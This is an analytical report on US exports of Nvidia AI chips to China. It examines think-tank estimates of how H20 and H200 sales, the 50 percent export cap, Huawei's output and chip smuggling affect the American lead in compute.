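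Meanwhile, the Chinese government had turned against the chip. IFP writes that regulators banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another cut-down Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. Epoch AI says more cautiously that China "restricted" H20 imports after the American reversal. Chinese commentary at the time focused on security. Asia News Network's *Demand for Nvidia’s H20 chip lacklustre in China* quotes an unnamed engineer at a Chinese internet company saying the company could not tolerate any potential risk and was "not that eager to buy". In the same article, Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, warned that customers around the world might abandon Nvidia if its chips had backdoors (hidden functions that could let someone steal data or shut the chips down remotely).

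It's hard to tell how much of this was pressure from Beijing and how much was a real loss of interest. An anonymous engineer's account is weak evidence about demand, especially when the government was discouraging purchases. The timing suggests pressure from Beijing. Chinese companies had been ordering over $7 billion of H20s a quarter in early 2025, and Chinese chips did not improve enough in the next few months to explain a fall to $50 million. Buyers may also have worried that Washington would reverse its policy again, making the chip risky to plan around.

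### What the July decision added

Nvidia sold roughly $60 million of H20s under the August 2025 licences, or about 5,200 chips at $11,500 each. Together, they have the arithmetic speed of roughly 800 H200s and the memory bandwidth of roughly 4,300. They increased the number of H20s China had bought by about 0.4 percent.

Almost all of China's H20 compute came from sales before April 2025, so the July decision accounts for at most a small share of the 1.4 million chips.

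The decision to allow H20 sales may also have slightly reduced the compute China gained from smuggled chips. Epoch AI found that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States first lifted the restriction, but could not tell whether demand recovered once it became clear that H20 sales would not resume.

The July decision would have mattered much more if China had accepted the chips. In August, Nvidia considered sales of $2 billion to $5 billion a quarter possible. A year at that rate would have come to about 700,000 to 1.7 million H20s, equivalent to 100,000 to 260,000 H200s in arithmetic speed or 600,000 to 1.4 million in memory bandwidth.

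## How far would unlimited H200 sales have narrowed the American lead in compute?

The Institute for Progress estimates that with no limit on H200 sales, the United States would have added 1.3 to 6.7 times as much compute as China in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, it would have added 21 to 49 times as much. These ratios cover only one year's new chips. Each country's total compute would have changed less, but sales of 3 million H200s would still have cut the American lead roughly in half.

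The 3 million figure comes from McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He and IFP both published in December 2025, before BIS capped the sales.

### IFP's model of B30A sales

The Institute for Progress built its model in October 2025 for the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell chip that Trump later refused to let Nvidia sell to China. The institute used total processing performance to convert chips into B300-equivalents. It forecast that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000.

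For the American figure, IFP estimated Nvidia's 2026 output at 4.34 million and divided that by Nvidia's 63 percent share of the advanced packaging capacity that almost all American AI chips need. For the Chinese figure, it averaged two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000, and added 50 percent for other Chinese chip designers.

IFP assumes that American customers get 75 percent of the chips that don't go to China, and customers in partner countries get the rest. With no sales to China, the ratio is 0.75 × 6.89 million ÷ 167,000, or 31.

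The effect of sales also depends on supply. If supply is elastic, manufacturers make extra chips for China and American customers lose nothing. If it is inelastic, every chip for China is one fewer for everyone else. IFP worked through nine scenarios:

| American-designed chips that go to China | Ratio if supply is elastic | Ratio if supply is inelastic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| 4% of all output, smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
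| 26% of Nvidia's output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all output | 1.6 | 0.9 |

For example, 26 percent of Nvidia's output is 1.13 million B300-equivalents, which brings China's total to 1.30 million. If supply is elastic, American customers get 5.17 million, or 4.0 times China's total. If supply is inelastic, they get 0.75 × (6.89 − 1.13) = 4.32 million, or 3.3 times China's total. In the bottom right corner, China has 1.1 times as much as American customers.

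(For the last elastic scenario, IFP's text has China buying 31 percent of planned output. The ratio of 1.6 requires 45 percent. The 31 percent is China's share of the total once manufacturers have made the extra chips, 45 ÷ 145.)

The 26 percent is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45 percent is more speculative. IFP bases it on 2024, when Chinese firms stockpiled chipmaking equipment and several foreign suppliers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue in China. The bottom row also depends on companies like Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their chips, starting to sell them to China or building large data centres there. IFP calls the inelastic version extreme.

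### What IFP changed for the H200

IFP kept Chinese spending the same as in the B30A scenarios but assumed the money would buy only 70 percent as much compute, in line with its estimate of H200 cluster costs. It also allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese government subsidies in each scenario, which is not enough to close the cost gap. IFP assumed that China would keep smuggling some Blackwells, since it could not buy them legally.

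IFP also switched from TPP, which credits the B300 with its FP4 speed, to FP8 speed. Huawei's chips cannot do FP4 arithmetic, so the switch raises their measured performance relative to the B300 by a factor of 1.5. China's 167,000 B300-equivalents become about 250,000, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute with no sales or smuggling falls from 31 to 21.

If American developers use FP4 wherever they can, the ratio rises again, to 49. IFP assumes FP4 triples the speed of about 70 percent of American output (all of Nvidia's chips and half of Google's), which multiplies the American total by 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 = 2.4.

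### Which range goes with which format?

IFP's report gives inconsistent results. Its summary says unlimited H200 sales would shrink the American advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The body gives a range of 4.0 to 1.3 if American companies use FP4 at scale, and 6.7 to 2.1 if they exploit FP4. Those are the same condition, so one of the descriptions must be wrong.

The higher range must be the FP4 case, because FP4 speeds up most American chips but only the smuggled Blackwells in China. IFP also attributes the 6.7 to 2.1 range to H200 clusters having 20 percent of the B300's price-performance, which is its figure for FP4. The description of the lower range is probably missing a "not".

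Rebuilding the two ends of the FP8 range from IFP's inputs supports this. Quantities are in millions of B300-equivalents at FP8.

| | Smallest sales, elastic supply | Largest sales, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Smuggled Blackwells (4% of American output) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| H200s | 1.13 × 0.69 = 0.78 | 3.10 × 0.69 = 2.14 |
| Chinese total | 1.30 | 2.67 |
| American total | 5.17 | 3.36 |
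| Ratio | 4.0 | 1.26 |

The 0.69 is 1 ÷ 1.45, from IFP's estimate of cluster costs. Rounding it to 0.70 lowers the last ratio to 1.24. The 1.2 in the summary and the 1.3 in the body are therefore probably the same result, calculated from slightly different inputs and then rounded. With FP4, the same calculation gives 6.7 at one end and 2.1 to 2.2 at the other.

The $15 billion subsidy does not seem to add to these totals. It is close to the cost of 276,000 smuggled B300s at $53,000 each, so it may pay for them. If it bought extra H200s instead, the top of the FP8 range would be about 3.4 rather than 4.0.

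IFP calls the H200 results moderately more favorable to the United States than the B30A results. The best case with sales is 4.0 in both reports, but in different units. Measured in FP8, the B30A's 4.0 would be about 3.7, and with full use of FP4 it would be about 3.4, because the B30A can do FP4 arithmetic too. Selling H200s instead of B30As therefore makes little difference at FP8, but quite a big difference if American developers move to FP4.

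### How much of the fall is due to the sales?

IFP's headline comparison exaggerates the effect of the sales. Its starting point, an American advantage of 21 to 49 times, assumes no smuggling, while its H200 scenarios include smuggled Blackwells. With the same smuggling and no legal sales, the advantage would be about 10 times at FP8 and 11.5 times at FP4. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce it to between 1.3 and 4.0 times at FP8 and between 2.1 and 6.7 times at FP4.

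Assuming no smuggling would be optimistic. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total compute. But IFP's assumption of 276,000 smuggled Blackwells may be too high. Those chips would have the FP8 speed of about 700,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all earlier years combined. The right baseline for 2026 is probably between 10 and 21 at FP8.

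The baseline is also very sensitive to Chinese production. If Chinese companies made twice as many chips as IFP expected, the ratio with no sales or smuggling would fall from 21 to about 10, while the ratio with the smallest H200 sales would fall only from 4.0 to 3.3. IFP's forecast for Huawei, 2.6 percent of Nvidia's output, still looks reasonable. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia that year.

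### McGuire's "two-to-three-year boost"

McGuire considers one scenario, in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He estimates that these sales would be about 9 percent of the compute Nvidia produces in 2026 and 3 percent in 2027. He says the 2026 sales alone would give China "at least a two-to-three-year boost" in the compute it can legally acquire at home.

The boost compares what China acquires in one year with what it could make in later years. McGuire assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. These figures are twice his median case, and he chose them to avoid overstating the effect of the sales. Huawei's fastest chip in those years has 76 percent of the H200's rated speed, so Huawei's output would equal at most 1.5 million H200s in 2026 and 3.0 million in 2027.

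With unlimited H200 sales, China would acquire up to 4.5 million H200-equivalents in 2026, about three times what it could make itself. McGuire writes "at least triple" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*. The estimate of two to three years comes from how long Huawei would take to reach 4.5 million, since it would fall well short in 2027 and get there in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

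The boost to China's total compute would be shorter. On McGuire's assumptions, the H200 sales would help China add up to 4.5 million H200-equivalents by the end of 2026, an amount that Huawei's production alone would add by the end of 2027 (1.5 million + 3.0 million). The sales would therefore put China's stock about one year ahead. The boost would last somewhat longer in his median case, or after accounting for Huawei's newer chips being slower than the 910C.

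The two-to-three-year figure also doesn't measure years of AI progress or how close China would come to the United States. McGuire's other numbers imply a ratio of American to Chinese compute. If Huawei produces 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia and China buys another 9 percent from Nvidia, China gets the equivalent of 13 percent of Nvidia's output. American customers, with three-quarters of the remaining Nvidia compute, would have about 5 times as much as China, which is within IFP's range. Without the sales, they would have about 19 times as much.

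McGuire counts only Nvidia and Huawei, and argues that including other companies would make the American lead look larger. He is probably right, since he estimates that Google alone produced about a third as much compute as Nvidia in 2025. But the omission also makes the boost from H200 sales look larger, because chips from other Chinese companies would add to what China could acquire without the H200, as would smuggled chips.

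McGuire also estimates that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the 2026 chips equally, each could build a data centre about three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, the largest then operating. Each company would have to put all 750,000 of its chips in one place. McGuire is also comparing a Chinese data centre built with 2026 purchases to the best American one of 2025, although he acknowledges that larger ones were under construction.

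### Could China have bought 3 million H200s?

McGuire justifies the volume of 3 million H200s by noting that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. Sales of that size would give China roughly the same share. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), cites a reported price of $27,000 per chip for Chinese buyers, so 3 million H200s would cost $81 billion. IFP forecasts that Nvidia will produce 4.34 million B300-equivalents in 2026, which would be worth about $230 billion at $53,000 each. If the H200s were added to that output, China would account for 26 percent of the combined value.

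Chinese companies had reportedly ordered over 2 million H200s by January 2026. One B300 has the FP8 speed of about 2.5 H200s, so IFP's smallest scenario is equivalent to about 2.0 million H200s and its largest to about 5.4 million. The orders therefore match the smallest scenario and are two-thirds of McGuire's figure. But orders may not become purchases, and buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need.

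Supply was a much bigger problem. According to IFP, Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and had made roughly 250,000 more by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Chinese import approvals. To deliver 3 million in 2026, it would have had to make 2.3 million that year, or about 575,000 a quarter. Nvidia had exceeded that rate before, when combined sales of the H100 and H200 peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. But by 2026 production capacity was scarce, and TSMC's chief executive had said demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times capacity. To make 2.3 million H200s, Nvidia would have had to make far fewer of its newer chips.

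China might plausibly have wanted 3 million H200s in 2026, but Nvidia would probably have chosen to make fewer. IFP's largest scenario looks unrealistic. The cap BIS announced in January was lower than any of these volumes.

Both analyses also assumed that the Chinese government would let the chips in. IFP reasoned that China had no competitor to the H200 and had not restricted it. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". But Michael Horowitz, writing alongside him for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted early reports that China might turn down the H200 as well.

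### From one year's chips to total compute

Comparing only new chips exaggerates the change in the American lead because it leaves out the chips both countries already have. By IFP's count, the Nvidia chips installed worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to 10.8 million H200s. Nvidia accounts for 63 percent of American-designed chips, so the total for all American designers was roughly 17 million H200-equivalents. Three-quarters of these, or about 12.9 million, were in the United States. China had about 2.0 million, if the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of its total.

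IFP forecasts that in 2026 the United States will add 13.1 million H200-equivalents of compute and China will add 0.63 million from Chinese-made chips. The table shows how selling 3 million H200s to China would change the ratio of American to Chinese compute, assuming elastic supply and measuring performance at FP8 precision.

| | Without H200 sales | With 3 million H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Compute added in 2026, no smuggling that year | 21 | 3.6 |
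| Total compute at the end of 2026, no smuggling that year | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| Compute added in 2026, with IFP's smuggling | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Total compute at the end of 2026, with IFP's smuggling | 7.8 | 4.1 |

With no smuggling in 2026, unlimited H200 sales would cut the ratio of American to Chinese compute added that year by a factor of almost six, but the ratio of total compute by a factor of about two. With smuggling, these two factors would be closer together. In both cases, the United States would end the year with over four times as much compute as China. Its lead would be smaller if chip supply could not grow much to meet the extra demand.

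In October 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. That is a ratio of about 7, close to the 7.8 in the table. By the same rough estimates, the world would have about 35 million H200-equivalents at the end of 2026. Another 3 million in China would raise its share from 10 percent to about 17 percent and reduce this ratio from 7 to about 4.

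IFP also appears to have slightly underestimated the American share. In Epoch AI's split, the United States received 80 percent of the compute that did not go to China (72 ÷ 90), while IFP assumed 75 percent. Using 80 percent would raise IFP's ratios by about 7 percent.

The 10 percent leaves out some of the compute Chinese companies can use, because they can also rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally permit this, subject to some screening. A count by owner instead of location is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, and its Chinese total excludes smuggled chips.

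The ratio of flows still indicates where the ratio of stocks is heading. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up 60 percent of all the compute ever sold (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5), so a few years of large H200 sales would bring the ratio of stocks close to the ratio of flows. The effect of a single year of sales would shrink over time, because 3 million H200s would be a much smaller share of the world's compute by 2028.

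All of these ratios are based on 8-bit speed, which probably overstates what older chips contribute to inference. Epoch AI found that the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, a measure that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Much of the American lead is in newer chips with better connections, so H200 sales might have narrowed the lead in inference by less than the ratios suggest.

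## How many H200s does the 50 percent cap allow?

The cap that BIS set in January 2026 allows exports of roughly 800,000 to 900,000 H200s. The most widely used estimate, from CNAS, is about 890,000 H200-equivalents. Analysts have estimated that this is two to four times what China would produce in 2026. Their estimates differ mainly because they expected China to make different numbers of chips. Epoch AI later forecast that Huawei's 2026 output alone would be about equal to the cap.

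### From American sales to a cap

The cap is half of each chip's American shipments, but Nvidia does not publish H200 sales. CNAS therefore starts from Epoch AI's estimate that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. The H200 only went on sale in 2024, and CNAS assumes that about 2 million of the 4.3 million were H200s.

CNAS takes the American share from Epoch AI's early 2025 data, in which the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI compute and countries other than China had another 11.5 percent. Nvidia could not legally sell H200s to China, so CNAS leaves China out. That gives 74.4 ÷ (74.4 + 11.5), or 87 percent, and CNAS uses 85 percent. The cap is then:

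- Nvidia's H200: 2 million × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000
- AMD's MI325X: 97,000 H200-equivalents × 0.85 × 0.5 = 41,000
- Total: about 890,000

In March 2026, the Institute for Progress made a similar calculation with an American share of 75 percent. It got 787,500 H200s and 29,600 MI325Xs, about 817,000 chips in all. The institute put the upper limit at about 1 million, in case total sales or the American share were higher than it assumed.

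The 75 percent figure is probably too low, because it is the American share of all the world's compute, including China's. With the 80 percent implied by Epoch AI's customs data, CNAS's method gives about 840,000 H200s.

The number of H200s sold is less certain than the American share, because both think tanks had to guess how many of the Hopper chips were H200s. A change of 100,000 in the number of H200s sold would change the cap by about 42,500.

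The cap also rises as Americans buy more H200s. IAPS expected it to grow by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first, based on how many Hopper chips Nvidia made in 2024. That looks far too high, since it would require Americans to buy 300,000 H200s a quarter. According to IFP, Nvidia's worldwide sales of H100s and H200s combined were 127,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and only 23,000 in the fourth. Even if all 23,000 were H200s, they would raise the cap by fewer than 10,000. CNAS and IFP treat the cap as nearly fixed, which seems right.

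### How firm is the cap?

The 890,000 figure assumes that BIS licenses only the H200 and the MI325X, the two chips subject to the 25 percent tariff. CNAS estimates that China could buy 2.3 million H200-equivalents if BIS licensed every eligible chip. By the same method, Nvidia's Hopper chips would make up about 1.8 million of those and AMD's chips the rest. BIS could license all of these chips without changing the rule. But Nvidia would have to find or make nearly a million H100s for China, and it had almost stopped selling Hopper chips.

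BIS can also change the cap. According to IAPS, no law prevented the administration from extending the policy to Blackwell and Rubin chips, although Congress was considering several bills to limit exports. Extending the policy would probably matter more than raising the percentage for the H200, because American companies were still buying Blackwells in huge numbers and a 50 percent cap on those would keep growing.

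The rule's conditions protecting American supply could keep exports below the cap. IFP considered how those conditions would apply to the roughly 700,000 H200s Nvidia had in stock in late 2025 and to newly made ones.

IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting the existing stock of H200s would take chips from Americans. The reported Chinese price of $27,000 was below online US prices of $30,000 to $34,000. On IFP's reading, one American customer who wanted the chips at the Chinese price would be enough to show diversion. But some customers could reportedly get H200s for as little as $17,000 to $19,000, so BIS would need Nvidia's private order and pricing data to settle the question.

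IFP found strong evidence that making new H200s for China diverts supply from American customers. An H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a Blackwell B200 needs eight stacks of the same type. If memory makers cannot produce any more, each new H200 deprives American customers of 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 of a B200. At 8-bit precision, they would lose 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion operations per second and China would gain 1,979 trillion, so the United States would lose 1.7 times as much compute as China gained. IFP presents this as the maximum trade-off because it assumes that memory supply is completely fixed.

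If BIS enforced these conditions strictly, it would probably approve at most the 700,000 chips that Nvidia already had.

### Twice, 250 percent or four times?

CNAS says the cap would let China buy over twice what its factories would make in 2026. In January, IAPS put the amount allowed at about two years of Chinese production. Its later brief, *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, says exports at the cap would increase China's total processing power by over 250 percent relative to its projected 2026 baseline. IFP says exports at that level would give Chinese developers about four times as much compute as China could manufacture in 2026.

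The table shows the yearly Chinese chip production that each claim is based on, in H200-equivalents. CNAS and the January IAPS memo state their figures, and the other two figures come from dividing exports by the claimed multiple.

| Claim | Exports | Yearly Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Over twice | 890,000 | 390,000 |
| About two years of production | 900,000 | 227,400–606,400 |
| A rise of over 250 percent | 890,000 | under 356,000 |
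| About four times | 817,000–1 million | 204,000–250,000 |

CNAS averages two forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, using all the HBM it could get. CNAS treats this as a forecast for the whole country. Bloomberg expected 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a planned successor, the 910D. CNAS converts them by TPP, which makes a 910C worth 0.76 of an H200, and assumes that a 910D would match an H100:

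- SemiAnalysis: 300,000 × 0.76 = 228,000
- Bloomberg: 600,000 × 0.76 + 100,000 = 556,000
- Average: about 390,000

The cap is 3.9 times SemiAnalysis's forecast of Chinese production but only 1.6 times Bloomberg's. IFP does not give the production figure behind its "four times", but that figure must be close to SemiAnalysis's. It is much lower than IFP's own forecast from late 2025, which was equivalent to about 630,000 H200s. Under that forecast, exports at the cap would be 1.3 to 1.6 times Chinese production.

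The 250 percent claim is nearly the same as CNAS's. A rise of 250 percent means that exports are 2.5 times production, and CNAS's figures give 2.3 times.

However, China had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H200s at the end of 2025, so another 890,000 would have increased this stock by about 45 percent. The brief's reference to China's "total processing power" could give the false impression that all of China's compute would more than triple. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that, later in 2026, IFP estimated that China had access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including about 1 million through foreign cloud services. The cap is less than 20 percent of that.

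### Huawei made more than the forecasters expected

In September 2026, Epoch AI forecast that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H200s. That is more than twice CNAS's estimate for the whole country, and almost exactly as much compute as the cap allows. If other Chinese chipmakers added another 50 percent, as IFP assumed in 2025, the cap would equal about two-thirds of China's production for the year.

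CNAS had warned that production could be much higher if China solved its shortage of HBM. Huawei partly avoided the shortage by designing the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses a slower, more plentiful type of memory. The table breaks down Epoch AI's forecast by chip, with conversions based on each chip's TPP.

| Chip | Number | Memory | H200-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
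| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

These add up to about 870,000, slightly below Epoch AI's total because of rounding.

Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed, the 1.5 million chips together equal about 800,000 H200s, which is still close to the cap. The 950PR has only a third of the H200's bandwidth, but the other chips have more bandwidth relative to their speed.

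There are better reasons to doubt that Huawei's output makes the H200 unimportant. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. The chips with Chinese HBM are equivalent to only about 120,000 H200s, less than a seventh of the cap. Epoch AI's median forecast is that Chinese HBM alone could support roughly 1 million H200-equivalents a year by 2028. Huawei could keep making chips with slower memory in the meantime, but they would suit fewer kinds of work. Its software also makes its chips less productive than their specifications suggest.

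The total of 1.5 million chips is also uncertain. It matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations, which Epoch AI cites. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports a revenue forecast that works out to only $8,000 per chip if Huawei sells 1.5 million, while Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT. The 1.5 million figure is probably too high unless the 950PR is much cheaper or the revenue forecast leaves out chips that Huawei installs in its own data centres.

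### Comparisons with data centres and companies

CNAS also found that the 890,000 H200-equivalents allowed under the cap would have twice the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, based on capacity announced by December 2025, and nearly as much as OpenAI's fleet. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek on par with Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Tennessee, as of March 2026.

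These comparisons soon became outdated as American data centres grew. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That puts Colossus 2 at roughly 1.16 million H200-equivalents, about four times the level IAPS had used for March. Exports at the cap would therefore provide about three-quarters of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, down from twice its capacity less than a year earlier.

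The comparison with OpenAI may have been out of date when CNAS published it. CNAS used an estimate for October 2025, while IFP says OpenAI had about 2 million H200-equivalents by the end of that year, which would put the cap at 45 percent of OpenAI's total. Part of the difference between the two estimates may come from IFP's use of TPP, which favors Blackwell chips. CNAS expected the American lead to widen if exports stayed fixed and American compute kept roughly tripling each year.

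IAPS claims that DeepSeek could theoretically serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s, about as many users as OpenAI reported. That is 8,000 monthly users per chip, which might be possible if most people asked only a few short questions. But OpenAI had about 20 times as much compute for a similar number of users. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI also uses its chips for training and research, but the gap suggests that IAPS's estimate is for a much lighter service than OpenAI's.

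The cap still looks very large compared with Chinese data centres. The site in Epoch AI's November study, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces its growth from the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. Exports at the cap would supply 11 sites of that size. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 104,000 H100s in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

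According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch measured the cooling equipment, worked out how much power it could support, and inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales. It then made rough checks of the power estimate against the site's electrical substation and backup generators.

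DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). Each chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an H200, so 160,000 would match about 81,000 H200s. The 280,000 H200s in IAPS's comparison would give DeepSeek about 3.5 times as much compute.

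## Would licensed chips add to China's compute or replace other sources?

Licensed H200s would mostly have added to China's compute in 2026. Chinese factories could not meet demand, and the H200 is a poor replacement for the faster Blackwell chips that Chinese companies were smuggling in or renting abroad. This changed on 16 November 2026, when BIS issued a rule restricting the rentals. The effect of a sale on American buyers depends on whether Nvidia takes the H200s from stock or makes new ones.

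### Would the sales slow Huawei?

The administration and Nvidia argued that American chips would take customers away from Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, the hope was to meet China's needs well enough that firms like Huawei would lose their motivation to develop competing chips. If that argument is right, part of each H200's compute would replace compute from Ascend chips that Huawei would otherwise have sold, leaving Huawei less money for its next chips.

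Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to speed up as the United States tightened its controls. Those chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. But demand for AI chips was growing quickly everywhere, so the timing is some evidence, but not proof, that the controls caused the faster rollout.

Huawei's 2026 output, which may be better evidence, was on course to be more than twice what CNAS had expected from all of China. This suggests that the limits on Chinese production are looser than critics of the sales assumed. However, Huawei had announced both of its 2026 chips by September 2025, three months before Trump allowed H200 sales, so the sales would probably have come too late to affect those chips.

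The Institute for Progress (IFP) replies that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Chinese customers want. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an H200 sale doesn't reduce its output. CNAS and McGuire argue similarly, citing shortages of chipmaking equipment and memory.

Memory seems to limit Huawei's output more than processor manufacturing does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 a month in its baseline scenario, so SMIC could make many more Ascend processors than Huawei has memory for. If Chinese memory makers catch up, demand could start to limit Huawei's output, which would strengthen the administration's argument. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain behind Nvidia this decade even if Huawei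 and the memory makers meet their targets.

Nvidia's past sales don't seem to have discouraged Huawei much. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia legally delivered about 1 million chips to China in 2024, while Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Huawei still aimed to expand production to 400,000 chips.

The American cap allows about 890,000 H200-equivalents, roughly Huawei's forecast output for 2026. Even if sales at the cap cut that output by a quarter, or about 220,000 H200-equivalents, China would still gain about 670,000. The sales could leave China with less compute only if they held back Huawei's production for several years. That is possible, but nobody seems to have estimated it. Beijing would also have to allow the imports, which it can block to protect Huawei's market, as it did with the H20.

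### Do Chinese developers depend on Nvidia?

The administration also argues that sales keep Chinese developers on American software. Most still seem to use it, at least for training. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that Chinese companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models (the first and usually longest stage of training). One exception is Zhipu, also called Z.ai, which said in a job posting that it had trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips.

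*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, a paper from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covers the 4,000 models that users had downloaded most as of May 2026. Zhipu is the only notable developer it records using Huawei's chips for training. But many developers don't disclose their hardware, and a Chinese company that uses restricted Nvidia chips has an obvious reason not to.

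Supporters of sales can argue that Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia's software is worth preserving, and critics can answer that it survived several years of export controls. Both are right, but smuggled and rented Nvidia chips run the same software as licensed ones. As long as developers could get those chips, the United States didn't need to license H200s to keep them using Nvidia's software.

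### How much compute do smugglers supply?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. (An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.) Epoch AI combined two estimates, one of chips leaving legal supply chains and one of chips on sale in China.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news reports. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power:

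- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, to a front company that was sending them on to China.
- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

Epoch AI then lowers its estimate to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators and journalists find 25 percent of diverted compute, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

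A rough version of the calculation gives about 610,000 H100-equivalents, not far from Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for diversion. It assumes that three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. Adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents, which is then multiplied by 0.8 to account for inaccurate reporting and divided by 0.25 to account for undetected diversion.

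Epoch AI calculates its resale estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that a typical seller sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for the period when the United States was blocking the H20. It then adds some chips for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

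| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined range starts higher than either separate range because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, and the two draws are rarely both very low. This would be reasonable if the estimates were independent, but several cases appear in both, so the lower end is less certain than it looks.

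The detection rate is the biggest uncertainty in the diversion estimate. Epoch AI considers rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and that range alone changes the estimate by a factor of eight. Trade data provide a partial check. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports Epoch AI's September 2026 finding that trade figures were consistent with smugglers moving over $3 billion of chips through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. At about $30,000 per chip, that would be around 100,000 chips on one route, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 on all routes in 2024 and 2025.

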